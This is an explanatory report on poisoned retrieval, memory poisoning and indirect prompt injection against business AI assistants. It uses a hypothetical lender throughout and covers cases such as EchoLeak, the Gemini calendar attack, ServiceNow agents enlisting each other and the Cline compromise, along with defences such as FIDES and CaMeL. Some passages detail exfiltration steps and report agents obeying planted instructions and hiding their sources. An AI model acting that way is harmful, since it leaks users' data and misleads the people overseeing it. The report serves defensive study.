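The researchers tested both defences, RAGPart and RAGMask, on 57,638 financial documents. The hardest attack rewrote irrelevant documents so that the system would retrieve them for particular questions. Without a defence, the system retrieved at least one planted document for 83% to 95% of questions, depending on the search model. RAGPart reduced this to between 4% and 14%, and RAGMask to between 5% and 7%. These rates measure only whether the system retrieved planted documents, so they cannot be compared directly with the table above.

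Both defences also made ordinary searches worse. With the best of the four search models, the system found a relevant document for 79% of questions without a defence, 60% with RAGPart and 67% with RAGMask. An assistant that finds nothing relevant for a third of questions would frustrate the lender's staff, although the paper describes this as preserving usefulness. The researchers reported RAGMask's protection and its effect on ordinary searches at different settings, so it is unclear how much worse searches would be at the reported level of protection.

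Neither defence would stop the broker, whose document is about commission and needs no disguise. Search models measure relevance, and a false answer can be as relevant as a true one. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a passage that names Berlin as the capital of France.

### Detecting suspicious agreement

TRACE, a detector from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, looks for several passages that push the model toward the same answer. It calculates how much each token in a passage affects the model's output. If x is the sequence of token vectors and y is the start of an answer, the influence of token i is

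‖∇ log P(y | x)‖,

where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to that token's vector. It measures how much the log-probability of y changes when the vector shifts slightly. If the same influential words recur across several passages and pass a second check, TRACE raises an alarm. The words it finds often reveal the answer the attacker wanted.

The researchers tested TRACE against PoisonedRAG, with five planted texts per question. At a balanced setting, averaged over three small open models, it flagged 88% of poisoned searches and 13% of clean ones. If the lender withheld every flagged answer, employees would still see the answers from about 12% of poisoned searches and would lose 13% of the answers from clean ones.

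The false-alarm rate could be much higher on company files, which often repeat the same fact. In a test of only 17 questions, TRACE raised an alarm 39% of the time when at least three clean passages supported the correct answer. Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE as a first screen, because most alarms will be false when attacks are rare. It is not designed to catch a single planted text, such as CorruptRAG's. TRACE also needs the model's weights, so the lender could not run it on its rented model.

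### One false write-up and a security agent

The worst result in the experiments above is a wrong answer, but *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) studies agents that act on what they retrieve. These agents test software for security flaws and consult a library of 8,651 write-ups of earlier work. For each case, the researchers wrote one false write-up, which took 30 to 60 minutes, and recorded whether the agent's strategy came to depend on the write-up's false claim.

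They tried this on 11 real software flaws with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent rejected false claims about three well-documented flaws. It adopted all seven false claims about recent flaws that concerned how the software behaves while running. It rejected the remaining claim, which an earlier Claude model had adopted, citing specific details of the software.

Park and colleagues conclude that an agent rejects a false claim when it can check the claim against the code it can see or against its training. Otherwise it tends to believe what it retrieves. This is plausible, but the evidence is partly circular, because the researchers sorted claims into these categories partly by how the agent behaved. They also supplied the false write-up directly in some tests and withheld correct ones in others, so the results show what happens when a false document has little competition.

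In five cases where agents had always adopted the false claim, the researchers told the agents to separate claims they could verify from those they could not. Adoption fell to zero in four cases and to nearly zero in the fifth. The agents could rely on source code instead in these cases, and the instruction would help less where no better evidence existed. Retrieving several sources also reduced adoption, but only if a correct one was available.

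The lender's document assistant could check a claim about commission against the signed broker contracts. If someone planted an email with a false report that a regulator had changed the rules yesterday, the assistant might find no other document on the subject. It should then tell the employee that it has only one source, which is unconfirmed.

### Why one false memory lasts

A false document affects an answer only when a search finds it. But some assistants read their stored notes in every conversation, so a false note can affect answers on any subject. The assistant adds to these notes over time, and a false one remains until someone deletes it or it expires. Larger systems search their notes as they search documents, so a false note there must meet the same two conditions as a planted text.

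Suppose a thief with access to a customer's email account poses as her and tells her lender's AI support agent that she now prefers refunds to go to an account ending in 4471. The agent saves this preference. Six weeks later, after the customer has regained control of her email, she complains about a duplicate fee, and the agent sends her $80 refund to the thief's account. The latest ticket contains nothing suspicious. Deleting the saved preference may not be enough, because the payment record now appears to confirm that the account is hers.

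The delay also makes testing harder. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the technology company Conscia says that testing an assistant in one sitting reveals little about how it will behave after weeks of accumulating memory. He adds that most demonstrations of memory poisoning so far have come from security researchers. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three such attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, which plant records that influence an agent's later plans or actions.

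### Companies that asked to be remembered

The clearest evidence of memory poisoning outside the laboratory comes from marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons were links that opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combined a request to summarize the page with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

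The researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups, in more than a dozen industries including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. Some prompts contained only an instruction to treat a site as an authority, while the most aggressive included whole paragraphs of advertising copy for the assistant to store. The researchers traced the practice to free tools that add such buttons to a website. The tools' makers promote them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

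The study counted attempts but does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. Microsoft reports that the effect varied by assistant and changed over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier results in its own Copilot. The number of attempts could be much higher than 50, since the researchers looked at links in email and most visitors would see the buttons on websites. Microsoft also sells products that detect these links, so it has an interest in the threat seeming serious.

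Microsoft's protections include separating users' instructions from outside content, which might work against instructions in documents. But when someone clicks one of these links, the text arrives in the box where the user normally types, so the assistant may treat it as the user's own request. If an employee of the lender clicked such a button on a credit bureau's blog, they could get biased advice months later when comparing credit bureaus and would have no reason to connect that advice to the click.

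### False context that nobody planted

A rival view is that most false context is accidental and comes from old or conflicting company files. Suppose the lender shortened its payment holiday for customers in hardship from three months to two, but the shared drive still holds 14 copies of the old policy and only one of the new. All 15 get nearly the same score because the two versions differ by one word. If the software in effect picks five of them at random for each question, it includes the new policy for about a third of questions. For the rest, the model receives only the old rule and answers "three months", so the old copies meet both of PoisonedRAG's conditions without an attacker.

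Memory can go wrong in the same way. A saved record of a customer's preference may be accurate at first but becomes false when she changes banks. The support agent may also misunderstand a message and save the error.

The evidence for this view is mostly indirect. Kasabji observes that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely, which suggests that deliberate cases are rare but does not show that accidental ones are common. Even when they were not under attack, the systems in Jung and colleagues' tests answered about half of the HotpotQA questions wrongly, but those errors had many possible causes, and the tests did not involve outdated company files. Microsoft's 50 prompts show that some companies plant false context on purpose, but without a matching count of accidents, it is unclear which is more common.

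A company could find out where its wrong answers come from by tracing a sample of them to the passages the model read and recording how those passages got into the collection. At the lender, stale policies would probably far outnumber planted ones, because every policy change creates some. The planted ones might still do more damage, because an attacker chooses questions where a wrong answer is profitable. Correcting fifty answers based on an old policy at $20 each would cost $1,000, while one planted set of bank details could redirect a much larger payment.

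### Restricting who can write to the index

Most research on defences deals with false texts only after they have entered the collection. Of the 135 studies that Xu and colleagues selected, 42 mainly concern attacks that plant false knowledge before a search, but only four mainly concern defences at that stage. The numbers depend on which of the 552 eligible papers the researchers chose, but that choice alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

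The simplest such defence is to limit who can add or change documents. The lender could keep approved policies in a separate index that only the compliance team can edit, and stop brokers' emails from entering it. The broker's document, however well written, would then fail the retrieval condition for any question the assistant answers from that index alone. A log of changes would also show who added a passage and when.

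This protection does not depend on recognising a false text, so it works as well against CamoDocs as against a plain lie. It fails if an authorised employee adds a false document or approves one without checking it, and it does not protect against old policies already in the index. It also makes the assistant less useful, since employees sometimes need to know what a broker wrote. Park and colleagues note the same trade-off for security agents, which most need outside information when a flaw is too new for trusted sources to cover.

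### Ranking sources and setting expiry dates

The lender could keep outside documents searchable but rank them lower. If the software adds 0.1 to the score of every approved policy, the commission policy rises from 0.96 to 1.06 and ranks above the broker's document at 1.00. But if the broker has planted five documents and k is 5, the policy returns to the top five alongside four planted documents, so the model receives the 2% figure once and the 3% figure four times. Ranking therefore works better with a firm rule, such as searching approved policies first and using other documents only when the policies contain no answer.

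An assistant can also trust too much of what a source contains. Microsoft warns that an assistant that treats a website as authoritative may give strangers' comments there as much weight as the site's own content. At the lender, a folder called "Compliance" should rank higher only if the compliance team controls what goes into it.

Expiry dates mainly guard against accidental errors. If the software removed a policy from the index when its replacement took effect, it could no longer retrieve the 14 old copies in the hardship example instead of the new one. But the lender should not simply prefer the newest document, because a planted one may be the newest. It is safer to use the date a named owner last approved the text.

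A 30-day limit on memories would have removed the thief's note before the refund six weeks later, but the agent would also forget genuine preferences and have to ask again. Kasabji recommends recording where and when an assistant learned each thing, and reviewing memories from unverified sources and setting them to expire. The lender could go further by never storing bank details as notes, since the account system already holds them and checks any changes to them.

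### Visible memories and cited answers

Most assistants let users see and delete stored memories, and Microsoft advises people to check theirs and remove any they do not recognise. This would reveal a blatant advertisement, but a user might overlook an entry that names a familiar website as a good source, assuming she had saved it herself. It also depends on users checking. Microsoft suggests that security teams search email, chat messages and click records for links that contain an AI assistant's address and words such as "remember" or "trusted". Such a search can show who may have clicked a link, but not whether the assistant stored anything.

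It would be better to show a memory when it affects a decision. Before sending the $80, the support agent's software could show the customer the destination account and the date and source of the note that supplied it. If she saw that her refund was going to an unfamiliar account because of an email she did not remember sending, she would have a reason to object. IT Pro's experts also recommend that a person approve irreversible actions such as payments.

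Citations can also show which document an answer came from. If the assistant answers "3%" and links to a broker's email, an employee can see that the figure did not come from the lender's own policy. A link labelled only "Commission guide" would help much less, so the citation should also show the document's author, date and approval status. Even a correct citation doesn't prove that a statement is true, and an employee who trusts the assistant may never open the link.

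Microsoft also suggests asking an assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and provide references. That can expose a planted source, but the explanation comes from the same model that received the false text and may leave out the passage that led to the recommendation. A log of the passages and notes the search software gave the model is more reliable, if the lender's engineers kept one.

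## Instructions hidden in business content

A broker who emails a lender a false commission figure can mislead the lender's AI assistant about one fact. In an indirect prompt injection, he also writes instructions into the email, and the assistant may carry them out. This can do more harm than a false statement because it lets the attacker use whatever the company has connected to the model, such as customer records, email or refunds. Instructions planted in an assistant's memory work the same way but last longer.

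### One stream of text

Suppose a customer emails the lender's support agent about a late fee. The email and the lender's instructions reach the model as one sequence of tokens, x₁ to xₙ. The model then calculates

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the reply or tool request is complete. Nothing in the formula records who wrote which token. Training gives the model a tendency to take its task from the lender's text and to treat the email as material for that task, but this tendency can fail when the email contains a clear and plausible request.

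The lender's engineers can put markers around the email and add a rule that the text between them is only information. This makes attacks harder, but the markers and the rule are more tokens in the same sequence. An attacker can present his order as a step the agent must take before answering the customer, so that obeying it looks like part of the lender's task.

A rule to ignore every request in an email would not suit the lender either, because some requests are legitimate, such as a customer asking to change her phone number. The agent has to work out which requests the sender is entitled to make, and it often can't tell from the text alone.

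### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The software sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text, such as a surname, separately. The database then treats that text as a surname, even if it looks like a command.

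In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. Developers who rely on it may expect an equivalent of the parameterised query, but a language model has no separate field for data such as the email. Blocking known attack phrases doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

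David C, a technical director at the centre, prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. The lender's support agent can refund $100, for example, so a stranger who can't tries to get the agent to do it. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and limit the damage, and that a company that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have to do without a language model for that job.

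This is an expert's judgement about how current models work, and he thinks there is a good chance, though not a certainty, that no full remedy will be found. Google takes a similar view, despite its commercial interest in sounding more hopeful. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection is not the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on".

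David C does accept the historical comparison with SQL injection. Programmers have known about SQL injection since the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software. The earlier wave ended after better defaults spread. If he is right that no equivalent remedy exists, the next one could last longer.

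### EchoLeak, from an email to stolen data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, found that an outsider could use Copilot to steal that material by sending a single email. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack worked.

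The attack began with an outsider's email that read like instructions to a human colleague and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts let it through. The email was also long and covered many office subjects, such as leave and training new staff. If Copilot's search software splits documents into passages, as the lender's does, each subject gave the email another chance to match someone's question.

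Next, an employee asked Copilot an innocent question about one of those subjects. Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own material, and the model followed the outsider's instruction to pick out the most sensitive information it had been given.

At this point nothing had left the company. To get the information out, the researchers had Copilot write a web address that pointed to their server and contained the stolen text. A server can record every address that a browser requests from it, so opening the link would send them the text. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but its filter did not recognise a less common way of writing them.

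The researchers then removed the need for a click by presenting the address as an image, which browsers fetch automatically. Microsoft let the Copilot page load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request, and it passed the data on. The researchers had also instructed Copilot not to refer to the email, so the answer did not cite it, and an employee who checked the sources carefully would have found nothing wrong.

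The full attack needed every safeguard to fail, so blocking the Teams route would have stopped it. But that fix alone would have left open weaker versions that the researchers had also found. In one, the employee had to click a link, and in another, they had to accept an invitation to a website.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and customers did not have to do anything. It told Aim Labs that no customers had been affected. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the attack on this widely used product the first real-world exploit of its kind, but reports no evidence that anyone used it outside research. Microsoft's assurance depends on its own records, since a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image and customers could hardly have confirmed it themselves.

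According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began stripping the unusual links and embedded images from outside content. It also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Stripping links and images blocks one way for data to leave, but it doesn't help the model distinguish a user's instructions from an attacker's. Excluding outside messages keeps any instructions hidden in them away from Copilot, but it also excludes some emails that an employee may need. Microsoft's June advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), describes another flaw that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information through Copilot. Microsoft classes it as command injection, a broader category than prompt injection, so it may not have been a repeat of EchoLeak.

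### A calendar invitation that copied private meetings

In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed a flaw in Google's assistant Gemini. The Hacker News explains that the attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. Gemini followed them only when the victim asked an ordinary question, such as whether she had meetings on Tuesday. It then read the invitation with the rest of her calendar, summarised her private meetings, wrote the summary into a new event and gave her a harmless reply. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event, so filters on outgoing links would not have stopped the attack.

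Gemini sent the data through a normal calendar feature, never to an unfamiliar website, and each instruction was something the victim might have asked for herself. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* quotes Miggo's conclusion that looking for suspicious patterns is an inadequate defence against such requests. Miggo showed this with one attack, but the reasoning applies more widely, because a request to summarise Tuesday's meetings is harmful only if the wrong person made it.

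Google confirmed the flaw and added protections. Neither account mentions any victims. Dataconomy (2026) reports that another company, SafeBreach, had already used a calendar invitation to take control of Gemini's agents and leak data.

### One ServiceNow agent that enlisted another

Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle internal requests, such as tickets for the IT department. Its Now Assist feature lets AI agents pass work to one another. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, tested whether a junior employee could exploit these handoffs.

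Costello created a user who could write tickets but could not read other people's, and had that user put instructions in a ticket's description. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. The agent read the instructions, which told it to copy the contents of a confidential ticket. It could not do this alone, so the software found a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the text into the first user's ticket, where that user could read it. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to send records out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

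The software's access rules worked as written, barring the junior user from the confidential ticket and allowing the administrator to read it. But the agents followed the junior user's text while acting with the authority of the administrator who had started the task. This is almost a textbook case of a confused deputy, with a second agent doing what the first could not.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. By default, the software put agents in the same place on one team and let them find each other. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that the company declined to change the product but made the risks clearer in its documentation. ServiceNow treated the behaviour as a matter for customers to configure. Costello agreed that the behaviour was expected, but found this alarming. The Hacker News (2025) quotes him as saying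 "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior".

ServiceNow has a point, because agents that can't cooperate are less useful and customers can change the settings. But Costello reports that most administrators don't know about the components that connect the agents, so few will change those settings. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it benefits when customers worry about them. Costello describes his own tests and no attacks on customers.

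### An attack with victims

The best-documented incident of 2026 affected Cline, an AI coding assistant whose developers work in public on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Anyone with a GitHub account can report a problem by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025 the developers added an agent, powered by Anthropic's Claude, to sort these reports. It ran inside their automated build system with broad privileges.

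*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) showed that a stranger could use this agent to reach the passwords that Cline's developers used to publish releases. Instructions in an issue could make the agent run the stranger's commands, which could tamper with stored files that the build system reused in other jobs, including those that held the passwords. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Khan got no reply when he reported the flaw, and published his findings on 9 February. That article traces the real attack to an issue with the injection in its title. Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* reports that Khan says someone else found his test and used it against Cline.

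Cline's developers fixed the vulnerability in its agent on 9 February, but they also needed to replace every credential the attacker might have copied, as Trivy's developers would a month later. Cline's developers missed one publishing password, which the attacker used on 17 February to release a tampered version of Cline, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

The tampered version, which was available for about eight hours, installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent, on users' machines without asking them. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though the number of affected machines was probably lower, as with LiteLLM. The harm was modest. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), a public security advisory, describes OpenClaw as non-malicious and notes that the attacker changed nothing else in the program. Cline found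 no evidence that user data had leaked, but an attacker with the same access could have sent the same users password-stealing malware. Cline revoked the password and now publishes through a process that ties each release to its build on GitHub.

### Traps on the public web

Google looked for injections on a much larger scale in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google's researchers searched an archive of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month for known injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false matches. According to SecurityWeek, the remaining matches were pranks, attempts to turn AI agents away, attempts to influence search results, helpful guidance for agents and some malicious attacks.

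Few of the injections tried to steal data, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. The researchers saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025, and inferred that attackers were not yet using them at scale.

That is decent evidence about public web pages in early 2026 but weak evidence about company inboxes. Google did not scan email and left social media for a later study. A search for known patterns would also tend to miss text like the EchoLeak email, which was written to look like an ordinary message between colleagues.

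Criminal interest seems to have grown since then. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for such attacks. Hidden text on a website proves an attempt, but a theft happens only if an agent with access to money visits the page and follows the instructions.

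Demonstrated attacks still far outnumber incidents with known victims. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counts four research teams that successfully attacked AI agents, including Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, within ten days in July 2026. Researchers publish their successful attacks but thieves don't, so real attacks are more common than this comparison suggests, though by an unknown amount.

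### What an injection test score means

Testers measure a model's resistance to hidden instructions by planting them in emails, web pages or tool results and counting how often the model obeys, which gives the attack success rate. A lower rate is better, but a strong or a weak system can have a rate of 1%, depending on the test.

The risk depends first on how many tries the attacker gets. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

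Someone can send the lender 100 different emails with little effort. Identical emails would help him less, because a model that resists the first will probably resist the rest.

Testers also have to let attackers learn from failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that attackers who adapted to 12 published defences beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Two of those defences had let through as little as 1% of attacks on a fixed test, but let through over 95% when the attackers adapted. The researchers gave their attackers ample computing power and also ran a contest with more than 500 people. The results show that a determined attacker can break most of these defences, but an ordinary thief may give up much earlier. They don't show how models released since then would score, but they are a good reason to distrust any score based on a fixed list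 of old attacks.

Tests also differ in what counts as a successful attack. In one that Nasr and colleagues used, the attack succeeds if the model prints a set phrase. In another, it succeeds only if an agent takes harmful actions with its tools, such as adding a stranger to a company's chat channels. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other, so a ranking should not combine the two success rates.

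The lender should therefore ask its supplier how many attack attempts each score allows, whether the testers could revise their attacks, and whether the tested agent had tools like those the lender's agent uses. It also needs to know how often the model completed legitimate tasks in the same test, because a model that ignored every request in an email would get a perfect security score while failing at routine work such as updating a customer's phone number.

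### Why most of a good detector's alerts are false

Many companies add a detector, a separate model that reads incoming documents and flags suspected injections. Suppose one catches 99% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and that one document in 10,000 is malicious. Among a million documents, 100 are malicious and 999,900 are clean. The detector flags 99 of the malicious ones and 9,999 of the clean ones, so the share of its alerts that are right is

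99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%.

The detector judges 99% of documents correctly, but only about 1% of its alerts are real because hidden instructions are so rare. Model scanners have the same problem with rare backdoors.

The lender could tolerate this false-alert rate. If it receives 2,000 emails and attachments a day, the detector produces about 20 false alerts a day and a real one every five days. At three minutes each, checking them takes about an hour a day. The greater danger is that an employee who has dismissed 100 false alerts in a row will dismiss the real one too. Automatic blocking would avoid that but would also stop 1% of legitimate mail, including some customers' requests for help with payments.

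For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Adding a second detector with the same error rates would achieve nearly the same result if its mistakes were independent, but both detectors are likely to wrongly flag the same documents. Google's web scan produced "an overwhelming number of false positive detections", many of them from research papers, educational posts and security articles that discussed prompt injection. The lender's own security newsletter could likewise set off both detectors every month.

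Only one of the 989,902 documents the detector clears is malicious, but that figure assumes attackers don't test their emails before sending them. An attacker who can buy the same detector, or build a copy from its answers, can rewrite his email until it passes and send only that version. Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless" as a security barrier, because an attacker needs only one that gets through. He is right about an attacker who has chosen the lender as his target and can keep trying, but his judgment is too harsh for a company that mostly faces copied attacks, since the detector would stop nearly all of them.

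## Limiting what a deceived assistant can do

Even a good detector lets some injected instructions through, so security engineers also plan for what the ordinary software around the model can still guarantee once the model has been deceived. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives designers the rule of thumb that an attacker who injects a prompt can get an agent to do anything its user could. An attacker could therefore get the lender's support agent to look up accounts, change contact details, email customers and refund up to $100 at a time.

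### Giving an agent less access

Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its current job requires. This limits the damage a deceived model can do, though it doesn't make the model harder to deceive.

Suppose the support agent and the document assistant share one permanent login that opens all 60,000 customer accounts. A thief who deceived either of them could reach every account, and the audit log would not show which one he had used. If the lender gave them separate identities, each would have its own login, and the document assistant's login would not need to open any accounts. The lender could also give the support agent short-lived permissions. When an email arrives from a customer's registered address, the account system would issue a pass that opens only that customer's account and expires after 15 minutes. A deceived agent could then expose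 only one account, and a thief who copied the pass would have little time to use it.

A valid login does not establish which actions an agent is authorised to take. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes this distinction and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. The ServiceNow agents, for example, followed text written by a junior employee while using an administrator's authority. Credentials limited to the ticket they were working on would have kept them out of the confidential one, provided the second agent had to use the same credentials.

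A company that limits single actions also needs to limit their total. An attacker who deceived the support agent 200 times could collect $20,000 in $100 refunds. A cap of $500 a day across all customers would slow the attacker, but once the agent reached the cap, honest customers would have to wait for an employee.

Least privilege offers less protection when the job requires dangerous access. The support agent has to read accounts and send email to do its work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the same problem with sandboxing, which confines a program to approved resources. If the sandbox permits email, a deceived agent can still send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

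### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses dangerous combinations of access. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it advises that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

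To steal data through an injected instruction, an attacker needs a way to reach the model, data worth stealing and a way to get that data out. Meta says an agent whose work requires all three should not act on its own, but should have a person approve its actions or use some other reliable check.

The lender's support agent has all three. The lender could remove A by accepting email only from senders it trusts, but that would exclude most customers. Without B, the agent could answer general questions but not discuss anyone's account. Without C, it could draft replies and refunds for an employee to send.

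The rule applies to a session, which ends when the agent starts again with an empty context. The lender could therefore have one session read the email and pass only a ticket category to a second session, which opens the account. This fails if the first session also saves notes that the second one reads, because those notes may contain the attacker's text.

A designer can apply the rule before writing any code, but it is coarse. An agent that emails a customer her own balance at her own address has all three properties and harms nobody. To allow that email and block a leak, the software has to check each action and the data behind it.

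### How labels follow data

Information-flow control uses labels to limit what a deceived assistant can do. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system in which Microsoft researchers adapted it to agents.

First, the software labels each piece of data by source and sensitivity. The source label is "trusted" or "untrusted". The sensitivity label can be a list of the people who may read the data.

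Second, the labels follow the data through every operation. Anything that draws on an untrusted source becomes untrusted, and only people who may read all of its sources may read the result. If S₁ and S₂ are the lists of readers for two documents, a summary of both has the list

S₁ ∩ S₂,

which contains only the people on both lists. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him early sales figures, and Marco has asked about them. Once the agent has read both messages, its draft has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it may not send the draft to Marco without asking. This prevents a leak even though nobody has attacked the agent.

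Third, the software checks the labels before each action. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data. Another allows a message only if every recipient is allowed to read all the data used to write it. Ordinary code makes these checks, so rewording an email has no effect on them.

Applied simply, these policies would make the support agent almost useless, because everything it decided after reading one customer's email would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the planner, the model that chooses the actions. The planner sees only a placeholder, such as "email 1", which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the task requires reading the text, a second, "quarantined" model with no tools reads it and puts its answer behind another placeholder. Willison proposed this division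 between two models in 2023.

When the planner needs to know part of the answer, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no or choosing from a fixed list. A choice among eight ticket categories carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, too little to contain an instruction.

### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, also uses two models but plans the whole task in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the planner sees the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a short Python program for the task. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the policies before every tool call. An email can affect which of the program's branches runs but can't add a step.

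FIDES plans as it goes, and its planner can read hidden text when necessary. This lets it handle some tasks that CaMeL could not plan in advance, but once the planner has read hidden text, its decisions count as untrusted and the policies block more of its actions.

### A forwarded letter at the lender

Suppose a customer disputes a fee and forwards a letter from a debt adviser. Hidden text in the letter tells the agent to email her account history to the adviser. The lender's engineers have set these rules:

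| Action | Can the customer's message influence it? | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Set the ticket's category | Yes | The answer must be one of eight categories |
| Write the reply | Yes | Every recipient may read all the data used |
| Choose the recipient | No | The address must come from trusted data |
| Change the address on file | No | The customer must confirm it after logging in |

The software labels the message and letter untrusted. It labels the account record trusted and readable only by the customer and support staff. The quarantined model reads the message and returns "fee dispute", and the planner receives only that phrase. The planner opens the account and has the quarantined model draft a reply from the message and the record. It then sends the draft, still hidden behind a placeholder, to the address on file. The email goes out even though the draft contains untrusted text, because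 the recipient comes from trusted data and is allowed to read it.

If the hidden text deceives the quarantined model, the worst result is a wrong category or a bad reply to the customer. If the planner reads the letter and tries to email the adviser, the recipient policy blocks the message because the address came from untrusted text. The reader policy would also block it because the adviser is not on the account record's list.

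The rule in the last row of the table stops an attacker from getting around the others. Without it, the attacker could use the letter first to make the agent change the address on file and then to request the account history. The software would treat the new address as trusted unless it had also copied the untrusted label into the account record.

The recipient policy also blocks a useful task. Another customer writes, "Please send my statement to my accountant", and gives his address. Her request is genuine, but the address has the same label as the adviser's, so the software cannot tell the two requests apart. The lender could let her log in and add the accountant herself, which would make his address trusted. Otherwise, an employee has to handle her request.

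### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a public set of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, with instructions injected into the data. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, using an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. They counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and none with the checks on.

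The count of zero successful attacks depends on two choices the researchers made. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES, which the researchers rejected after reading the cases. They did not count actions that the policies allowed, such as some Slack messages without links. They also labelled a type of data untrusted if any attack in the test used it. A company doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from, so it is more likely to mislabel data. EchoLeak, for instance, sent data out through a Microsoft service on an approved list, and a policy that trusted the same list would have allowed it.

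The protection came at a high price in completed tasks, even with no attack under way:

| Setting | Basic agent | Basic agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average task completion across the four settings fell from 84% for the basic agent to 50% for FIDES. Hiding text from the planner recovered some of the loss from policy checks, except in travel, where GPT-4o handled the placeholders badly. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. Better models can't recover all of the loss, because the policies deliberately block some tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how an injection works.

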